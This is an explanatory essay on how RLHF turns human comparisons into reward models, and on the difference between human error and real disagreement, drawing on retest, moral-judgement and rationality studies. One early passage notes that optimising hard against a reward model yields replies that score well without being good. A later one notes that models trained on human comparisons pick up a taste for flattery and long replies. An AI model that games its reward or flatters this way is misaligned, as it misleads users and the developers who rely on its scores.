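# Human error and human disagreement in learning values from human feedback

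## How AI systems learn values from people's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about its behaviour. Developers use it where they cannot write down what they want as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a tactful refusal, for example, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and train the AI system to produce output that the model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it remains one stage in the training of leading language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage will continue.

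A respondent is a person whose answers train or check an AI system. Papers in the field also use the terms annotator, labeller and rater. Respondents' answers heavily influence what the finished system favours. Respondents may be tired, misinformed or biased, but they may also disagree with one another for unrelated reasons, and the training process has no built-in way to tell these cases apart.

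### From a question to a trained system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised through September 2026) treats the method OpenAI published for its InstructGPT model in 2022 as the standard recipe. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals. Developers therefore first train it on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, until it replies in the expected form.

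The developers then choose a prompt, have the model write two or more replies to it, and ask a respondent which is better. This question is called a comparison. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The chosen reply also may not be good, since a respondent who sees two false replies will pick the less false one.

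The developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge an output to be. They usually take a copy of the language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for each reply, and train the whole model to score chosen replies above rejected ones. InstructGPT used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for this step. In the last step, the language model writes replies to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and optimising for it hard enough produces replies that score well but aren't good.

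In that last step, the reward model replaces the respondents and scores replies they never saw, so no person needs to read the replies.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. If A is ahead by 1, the probability that a respondent prefers A is 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 104 and 103 give the same probabilities as scores of 4 and 3, and a single score has no meaning on its own. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes this point as part of a broader analysis of what the formula can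 recover.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. If 73 of 100 respondents choose A, the gap that fits best is about 1. In training, the loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. With A ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a choice of A and 1.31 for a choice of B. The algorithm adjusts the scores until the total loss stops falling. Many researchers also multiply the gap by a number β, the rationality parameter, which represents how reliably choices follow the scores.

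The formula is simple because it leaves out much of how people judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind it: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers counts, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who is answering. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Using the formula means assuming that all respondents judge replies on the same scale, with the same amount of chance error, and that their answers are less consistent when two replies are closer together on that scale.

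People can depart from this by choosing in cycles, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different features deciding different comparisons. Someone may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training in such cases still settles on the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed choices on average, with more weight on the pairs that came up more often. If respondents compare the three pairs equally often and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by 73% to 27% each time, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the respondents had a clear favourite in each.

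Even where the fit is good, the score may not measure what the developers had in mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and the score as a summary of whichever aspects of a reply the respondent relied on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to such choices would predict them well, but it would also give high scores to confident mistakes.

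### Two uncertainties that lie with people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a general scheme in which developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and optimise an AI system against that model. If people answered every such question reliably and accurately, the paper argues, all the remaining uncertainty would lie in the machine learning, and a sound learning method would improve with more data. But people may differ a great deal in how well they answer, and disagreements between them will persist even when the quality of their answers is set aside.

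Irving and Askell give several reasons why a person's direct answer can be wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring members of their own group. Irving and Askell expect quick answers to reflect mostly fast, intuitive judgement, when the aim is to capture slow deliberation as well. People may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of medicine and law that the respondent never learned, and some questions need more fields of expertise than any one person has. People's ability to reason is also limited. Someone who knows all the relevant facts about a city still cannot work out its best transit system in a few minutes, or perhaps at all.

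Their fourth reason concerns the question more than the person, because the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, an experiment from economics, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half, while in another it may be a different amount. A researcher could learn a community's standard by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return.

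The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made the first uncertainty part of its research programme. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error in training. It adds that as AI systems become more capable, a model may increasingly have information that its rater lacks. For example, someone may have to approve code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. The agenda also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. That is a reasonable way to make error easier to study, but it doesn't address Irving and Askell's second uncertainty, because when two people disagree about values, there may be no such fact to discover.

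### What makes an answer good

Calling an answer wrong means comparing it with something, most reliably a known fact. Experimenters can ask known-answer questions, whose right answers they know and the respondents don't, and count how often people get them right. This works for questions about whether a summary misstates its source, but hardly works for questions about whether the summary is fair to the people in it.

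Experimenters can measure how consistent a person's answers are without knowing which answers are correct. They ask the person to make the same comparisons again later, and the share of answers that match is called the retest agreement. If someone picks A in March and B in April, having learned nothing relevant in between, at least one of those answers is poor evidence of what that person values. A match is weaker evidence that the answers reflect the person's values, because people can make the same mistake twice.

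The standard most directly relevant to values is a person's considered judgement, meaning the answer they would give with enough information, time and reflection. It is also the hardest to observe. How often two people give the same answer is useful to know, but it cannot serve as a standard of quality by itself, because people can disagree even after careful thought, or agree without it because they share a prejudice.

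Irving and Askell call the ideal form of considered judgement reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. They ask the reader to imagine a respondent who has had every bias pointed out in a helpful way, has access to all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as necessary. On this definition, an AI system is aligned if it acts on the answer the person would give under those conditions. The definition is attractive because it allows an answer to be wrong by the respondent's own standards, without needing an outside authority on what is good.

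It is doubtful that real people have such an equilibrium. Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is "a neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, correcting a person's errors may not reveal a complete and consistent set of underlying preferences. Moral judgement draws on many parts of the brain, and reasoning plays only a limited role in it, so where a person's reflection ends might depend on which argument they heard first or which bias someone pointed out.

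This doubt weakens considered judgement more as an ideal than as a practical standard. A researcher can give people the relevant facts and an extra hour, then check whether their answers change and whether the new answers stay stable. Some questions will yield one stable answer, but others may yield a range. In those cases, a reward model that assigns one precise score is more precise than the person's own judgement could be.

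### Error and disagreement

That yardstick lets us distinguish error from disagreement. Suppose a family views two flats and has to choose one. The daughter would normally pick the first, but she has a headache and ticks the wrong box. Her brother makes the opposite mistake. These errors are random. They don't consistently favour either flat, so they average out over enough viewings and family members.

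Now suppose the family saw the second flat on the one sunny afternoon of the month, and everybody overrated it. This is a systematic error, a departure from considered judgement that many people share or that has a steady direction. Bringing ten cousins along on the same afternoon would only make the family more certain of the wrong choice. It would help to change the conditions, such as by visiting again in the rain or looking at the heating bills.

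Finally, suppose everyone has seen both flats in all weathers and read the bills, and the father still wants the quiet street while the mother wants the short walk to work. This is persistent disagreement, a difference between people's considered judgements that remains when their errors are gone. More viewings will not settle it because neither parent is mistaken, so the family needs some other way of deciding, such as a vote or a trade.

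Random mistakes, shared errors and real disagreement look the same in the training data. Of the hundred respondents above, 73 chose A. The other 27 may have chosen by mistake. The 73 may have been misled by a confident tone that they would have seen through with more time. Or the 27 may want something different from a reply, and would make the same choice after long thought. In every case, the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 1 between the two replies' scores.

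### Human answers in training in 2025 and 2026

Human answers now make up a smaller part of training than they did for InstructGPT. According to Lambert, the change varies by stage. Text from stronger AI models has largely replaced human writing in the example answers used at the start of the process. Academic work finds that AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI models do much of the scoring, while people still supply the benchmarks and the correct labels. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models.

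The companies' disclosures are consistent with this but give little detail. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a section on crowd workers. An unofficial Chinese copy of Anthropic's card for the earlier Opus 4.7 describes such workers choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither source shows how much weight the workers' answers carry.

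Problems with human answers arguably matter less every year. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, and developers train directly on the result. Elsewhere, an AI can compare answers in place of a person. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two replies. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They also describe researchers doing without human annotators, and worry that this closes off ways for people to contest a model's values.

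The objection is right about volume, but it applies less to values, because automatic checks can't settle value questions. A program can verify a proof or count the sentences in a poem, but it can't judge whether a reply to a grieving person is kind. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made training on checkable answers famous, still had a final training stage that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences.

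AI graders also need a standard of correctness, which developers often take from people. Nvidia used *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, to train both ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and graders that write a critique before they give a score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to a text. General rubrics that people had written in advance did little better than chance at predicting which of two research reports people preferred. Rubrics that a model generated for each query did substantially better. That model's main training signal was a reward based on human preferences, supplemented by an AI grader's assessment of quality. Under Constitutional AI, people write the principles but make few or no comparisons of the kind the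 grader handles.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI comparisons are the reverse. But he also lists biases that human respondents pass on to models, including a taste for flattery and for long replies. The rule still shows what happens when a few human answers steer many automatic ones. Suppose ten thousand human comparisons train a grader, which then labels ten million more. The random errors in the human comparisons will mostly average out, but a shared preference for long replies will not. The grader will apply that preference so consistently that asking it the same question twice would never reveal the error.

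## How far one person's answers stay the same

An AI grader can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, but people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. The reason for the change matters when the answers are used for training. If the person has a firm view and clicked the wrong button, collecting more answers will reveal that view, but if they had no view, more answers will only add arbitrary choices.

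### Having no view, or making one up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated only weakly, and many people might as well have answered at random. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to people whose feedback is used to train AI systems. It uses the survey researchers' term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the spread of answers changes greatly. Non-attitudes also don't predict people's later behavior or fit with their other opinions.

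Someone can also start with no view and form one while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference, in which people put a judgement together from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Preference reversals are one sign of it. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people preferred gamble A when they chose between two gambles, but gave B a higher value when they valued each separately. Another sign is that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

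A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a respondent who prefers the cautious reply in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for caution, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. They object when the answers vary with something the model should not learn, such as the order of the replies on the screen, or when the respondent has no underlying preference.

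Retesting will not catch every answer that the developer misinterprets. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both will answer consistently, and the developer will mistake their different definitions for different values.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unsettled answers in two existing collections of human scores. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to score language models' replies, often on controversial subjects, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

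Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to retest people, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, using a language model to measure how close the prompts were in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. On this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

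Both shares include differences that a sensible person might intend. In PRISM, pairs were matched only on their prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so in about half of them the person gave different scores to different replies, which is what the dataset was meant to collect. In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judge that in four of the seven one prompt is more harmful than the other. By the counts in their appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations the person scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Without those, 134 inconsistent observations remain, about one in five of the 673.

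In PRISM, the typical (median) respondent was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, but the overall rate was only 19.9%. The two figures appear to come from different pools of pairs. An appendix repeats the count at the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs, of which 24,138 (54.9%) are inconsistent, close to the median. It does not explain how that pool was narrowed to the 683 pairs behind the 19.9% figure. In the larger pool, the rate is almost the same for loosely related prompts (54.0%) as for identical ones (54.8%). If people were wavering about the prompts, the rate should have been lower for more similar prompts. Differences between the replies are a likelier cause, so the 56.4% is weak evidence of how often someone changes their mind about the same thing.

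The firmest cases are 44 in which one person scored exactly the same prompt and reply, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example, with the scores one person gave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
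| Measurement artifact (confusion or carelessness) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

The sorting depends heavily on what the exchange was about. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude if they could not think of any reason to prefer one greeting to another, so all 18 generic exchanges unsurprisingly fell into that category. Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political values. The sample contains only inconsistent pairs, so it cannot show how often people gave the same score twice, but it does show that some respondents will use the whole scale on an exchange that gives them nothing to judge.

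The wording test comes closer to questions of value. Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs were judged to make the same request in different words. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and further apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Large gaps were common for the reactor (24.2%) and for a question about finding weaknesses in software (22.2%), but rare for a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%). This pattern would make sense if people rely on the wording when they don't know the subject. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two software questions differ slightly. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting" them, and the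 other asks for detailed steps.

### Does removing inconsistent people change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping highly inconsistent respondents flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores on one theme are as scattered as their scores on unrelated prompts. Most people's ratios were below 1, which suggests that their views had some structure.

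People whose scatter ratio was below the median scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews scores towards leniency and so will not cancel out. But the ratio measures how spread out a person's scores are, not whether they change their answers. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. A careful respondent who scores the harmless privacy questions near 0 and the dangerous ones near 90 will have a high ratio, while someone who marks everything about privacy as harmful will have a low one. The 13-point difference could therefore arise partly because some people draw finer distinctions.

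The researchers repeatedly drew five respondents for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure of 18.6% is very close to the sum of the two counts (28 out of 150, or 18.7%), so the effect of removing inconsistent people looks nearer to one verdict in nine than one in five. Li and colleagues also chose 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level scale of harm, where verdicts flip most easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

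### Objections to the study

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that a better statistical model could absorb the inconsistency, for instance by giving each respondent their own rationality parameter. They answer that different failures need different remedies, since a developer should drop a non-attitude but might keep a constructed preference and ask the question better next time. A single parameter per person can't separate these cases. They also point to the lean towards leniency, but this part of their reply is weaker because it depends on the measure of spread.

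Another objection is that the inconsistencies average out over enough people. The wording test supports this in one case but not the other. For the software questions, more than a fifth of people gave the two wordings scores over 30 points apart, yet the average scores differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor, the averages differed by 14.9 points. More respondents would have evened out the inconsistencies on the software questions but would not have removed the gap for the reactor.

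Inattention may also explain some inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and subject. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, though it is still a natural one when someone gives "Hello" three wildly different scores. They also concede that they cannot observe what people were thinking, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look the same from outside.

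They answer the complaint that checking is expensive with a worked example in which repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They grant that human preference data may matter less in future, but note that developers still use it in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data behind deployed systems, or how much harm they do there.

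### Asking again after three days

A direct retest avoids most of the difficulties with near-repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

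They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Where they had first called one reply "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%). Where they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%), which are too few answers to distinguish that rate from chance. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences. People would be expected to be more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones, but in a sample this size the difference could be due to chance. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 79% even if all 75 answers were independent, and they are not, because they came from only ten people.

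A simple formula turns retest agreement into an error rate. Suppose a person really does prefer one reply in each pair, and on any occasion picks the other by accident with probability e. Their two answers match if they get it right both times, with probability (1 − e)², or slip both times, with probability e²:

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If a person's repeated answers agree 68% of the time, then the error rate e is 0.20, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On this reading, one answer in five is wrong by the person's own standards, and 4 of every 68 matches are the same error made twice. The same formula gives an error rate of 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones.

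A retest agreement of 68% is consistent with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula predicts an 80% to 20% split when one reply's score is ahead by about 1.4, and two answers drawn from that split match 68% of the time. But the same agreement could also come from someone who has a fixed view on 36% of the pairs and guesses on the other 64%, because half of the guesses would match. A third round of questions wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict three identical answers 52% of the time. Ten rounds would. Someone who answers against their own preference one time in five would give ten identical answers on about 11% of the pairs, compared with 36% for someone who is either certain or guessing.

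The formula underestimates the error rate if people remember their first answers and repeat them, including the slips. If participants had repeated their first choice from memory in a quarter of the comparisons, the 68% would imply an error rate of 0.31 instead of 0.20. The formula overestimates the error rate if people change their minds, because it counts each real change as a slip. If people had changed their view on a tenth of the pairs, the error rate would be only 0.16. A passing mood could also change an answer without any slip. And because the five-step scale had a middle option, some of the mismatches may be people who went from a slight preference to "about the same", which is a much smaller change than the formula assumes.

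People's answers seem steadier on a retest when they are asked what a text is like rather than which text is better. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and repeated some pairs with the two replies swapped. People gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. An exact match is less likely by chance on a five-point scale than in a choice between two texts, so these people were considerably more consistent than 68% would suggest. But the repeats came within the same round, sometimes only a dozen or so questions later. Some of the consistency may come from memory, and the two studies together can't show how much.

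### Moral judgements over days and weeks

Moral questions are closer to what developers want to learn, and psychologists have retested people on them over longer periods. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting or making others die, three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, between 8% and 20% of participants changed their answer about whether the person should make the sacrifice. If that is the rate of switching from one session to the next, the formula gives an error rate of roughly 4% to 11%.

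The people who switched had not necessarily thought it over. In an earlier study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared judgements about these dilemmas with answers to two standard moral questionnaires. All three were about equally stable, and the changes in people's answers could not easily be explained by reasons. Wording also matters. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of framing on the same individuals and concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgements. Testing the same individuals is important because a difference between two groups who read different wordings doesn't show how many people would contradict themselves.

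Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, the kind of comparison that appears in AI training. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had waited. The study repeated questions often enough to look beyond a single change of answer. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features rearranged. The analysis covers the 52 people who completed at least half of the questions.

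On three easy questions, people chose their usual patient, meaning the one they picked more often, at least 99% of the time. On three questions that divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These percentages are higher than retest agreement, since someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will match their own earlier answer only 76% of the time. Because some people were much steadier than others, average retest agreement on the hard questions works out at around 80%. Individuals ranged from 50%, the rate expected from random choice, to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six questions.

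Carelessness explains little of this. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let people go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one of the hard questions, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to calculate how differently that person valued the two patients. On the hard questions, people changed their answers more when the two values were close. Some of that association may be a product of the method, since the weights came partly from the same answers, but it fits the longer response times and the Bradley–Terry assumption that choices become less reliable as the options get closer in value.

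This instability carries over to models that learn from the answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80% of pairs. To measure how much of the disagreement came from training on only one session, they repeated the test with a simulated participant who always followed a fixed rule. Those models agreed on about 89% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between two models of one person would have occurred even if the person had always answered consistently.

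## How people differ in their ability to answer

In the kidney experiments, a few people never changed an answer to a repeated question, while the least consistent gave the same answer only half the time. If respondents differ this much, a developer may gain more by choosing them well than by collecting more answers from everybody. But even a simple comparison requires several abilities, and people can be strong in one and weak in another. Someone comparing two replies about a medical treatment needs to know some medicine and to apply the same preferences from one comparison to the next. They should also notice when the wording is swaying them, and realise when they are too unsure for their choice to mean much.

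### Knowing the facts

Factual knowledge is the easiest to test, because the experimenter can ask questions with known answers. Qualifications and self-ratings are not safe substitutes for testing, though they take less effort to collect. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters and ranked them in five groups by roughly how closely they correlate with accuracy. Past accuracy ranked first. Expertise, which included knowledge tests as well as CVs and self-ratings, ranked last, behind personality and reasoning tests. Knowledge probably matters more in a comparison that depends on a single fact than in a forecast about world politics.

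General education is a poor guide to whether someone knows a particular subject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, surveyed 1,418 people with graduate degrees, nearly all of them American. Of those with philosophy degrees, 77% said they knew the trolley problem (a family of puzzles about killing one person to save five) and the moral principle that goes with it, compared with 9% of the others.

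### Reasoning consistently

Consistency is harder to test, because someone can have unusual preferences without being confused. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, avoided this problem by testing whether a person's choices could all have come from a single set of preferences. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. A computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one round, at four points to the euro.

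Here is a small example of two choices that contradict each other:

| Round | Limits | Chosen | Also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 blue or 50 red, or a mix | 20 blue, 40 red | 50 blue, 25 red |
| 2 | 50 blue or 100 red, or a mix | 40 blue, 20 red | 25 blue, 50 red |

In round 1, the person chose 20 blue and 40 red over 50 blue and 25 red. The rejected option has more points in both accounts than 40 blue and 20 red, so they must prefer 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. In round 2, they chose 40 blue and 20 red over 25 blue and 50 red. This rejected option has more points in both accounts than 20 blue and 40 red, so they must also prefer 40 blue and 20 red to 20 blue and 40 red. No set of preferences in which more points are better allows both choices.

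The economists' score measures how serious such contradictions are. In each round of the example, the allocation the person chose in the other round would have used only 80% of the budget. Shrinking both budgets by 20% would remove the contradiction, so this person scores 0.80. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The calculation also covers cycles of three or more choices.

The average score was 0.881, and 22.8% of participants had no contradictions. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, which is close to the scores of the least consistent tenth of real people:

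| Group | Score at or below which the lowest tenth fell | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.676 | 0.930 |
| Aged 16 to 34 | 0.734 | 0.979 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.595 | 0.882 |
| Least education | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Most education | 0.686 | 0.963 |

Choi and colleagues also simulated people who have fixed preferences but sometimes choose against them. They made the probability of choosing an option x proportional to exp(γ × U(x)), where U(x) is the option's value to the person and γ sets how sensitive the person is to differences in value. This extends the Bradley–Terry assumption from two options to a line of options, and γ plays the same role as the rationality parameter β. Choices are random at γ = 0, and the best option becomes more likely as γ rises. The real scores differ so much that respondents are unlikely to all share one β.

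Personal characteristics predict the score only weakly, together accounting for about 7% of the variation between people. With the other characteristics held constant, people aged 65 and over scored 5.1 points lower out of 100 than people under 35. The poorest households scored 3.3 points lower than the richest, the least educated people 2.6 points lower than the most educated, and women 2.4 points lower than men. The least consistent tenth of highly educated people did little better than the least consistent tenth of those with little education.

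The score seems to reflect more than patience with an online task. Households had 15% to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other circumstances. This is a correlation, so some other trait could explain both, but the estimate hardly changed when Choi and colleagues added measures related to people's constraints, preferences and beliefs.

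A person can get a perfect score for consistency and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, never contradicts themselves. But both accounts are equally likely to count, so in about half the rounds this person has the same chance of winning a smaller prize than the other account offered. The economists tested for such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and scoring the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Similarly, a respondent who always picks the longer of two replies would be perfectly consistent, even when the longer reply is worse.

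### Noticing one's own biases

Researchers usually detect a bias by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the answers change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save no one. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar story about a nuclear accident offered equivalent options. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

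Because the philosophers were randomly assigned a wording, a difference of 47 percentage points means that at least 47% of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. Showing each person both versions would help identify these philosophers, but the first answer affects the second. Participants who had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording split more evenly on the next one.

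One defence of the participants comes from the psychologist David Mandel, who has argued that "200 people will be saved" naturally means at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. On that reading, it is rational to choose differently when the wording changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second problem as much as the first. Experts, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact, should also have shown a smaller effect, but they did not.

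It is less clear how this kind of bias varies between people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students, and a review of many experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that judgements about freedom and responsibility varied with extraversion, even among people who did well on a validated test of knowledge about the free-will debate. Schulz and colleagues treat extraversion as an irrelevant influence. But unlike a change of wording, a personality trait lasts, and extraverts might still hold their views after long reflection. In that case the difference would be persistent disagreement, and correcting for it would erase a view that people really hold.

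### Knowing how sure to be

A person who is often wrong can still be a useful respondent if they know when they are guessing. Forecasters call this calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving every event the average chance, which doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. Good forecasters also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

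The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy in forecasting, reflects both skills:

score = 2(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 if they say 70%, but 0.50 if they say 90%.

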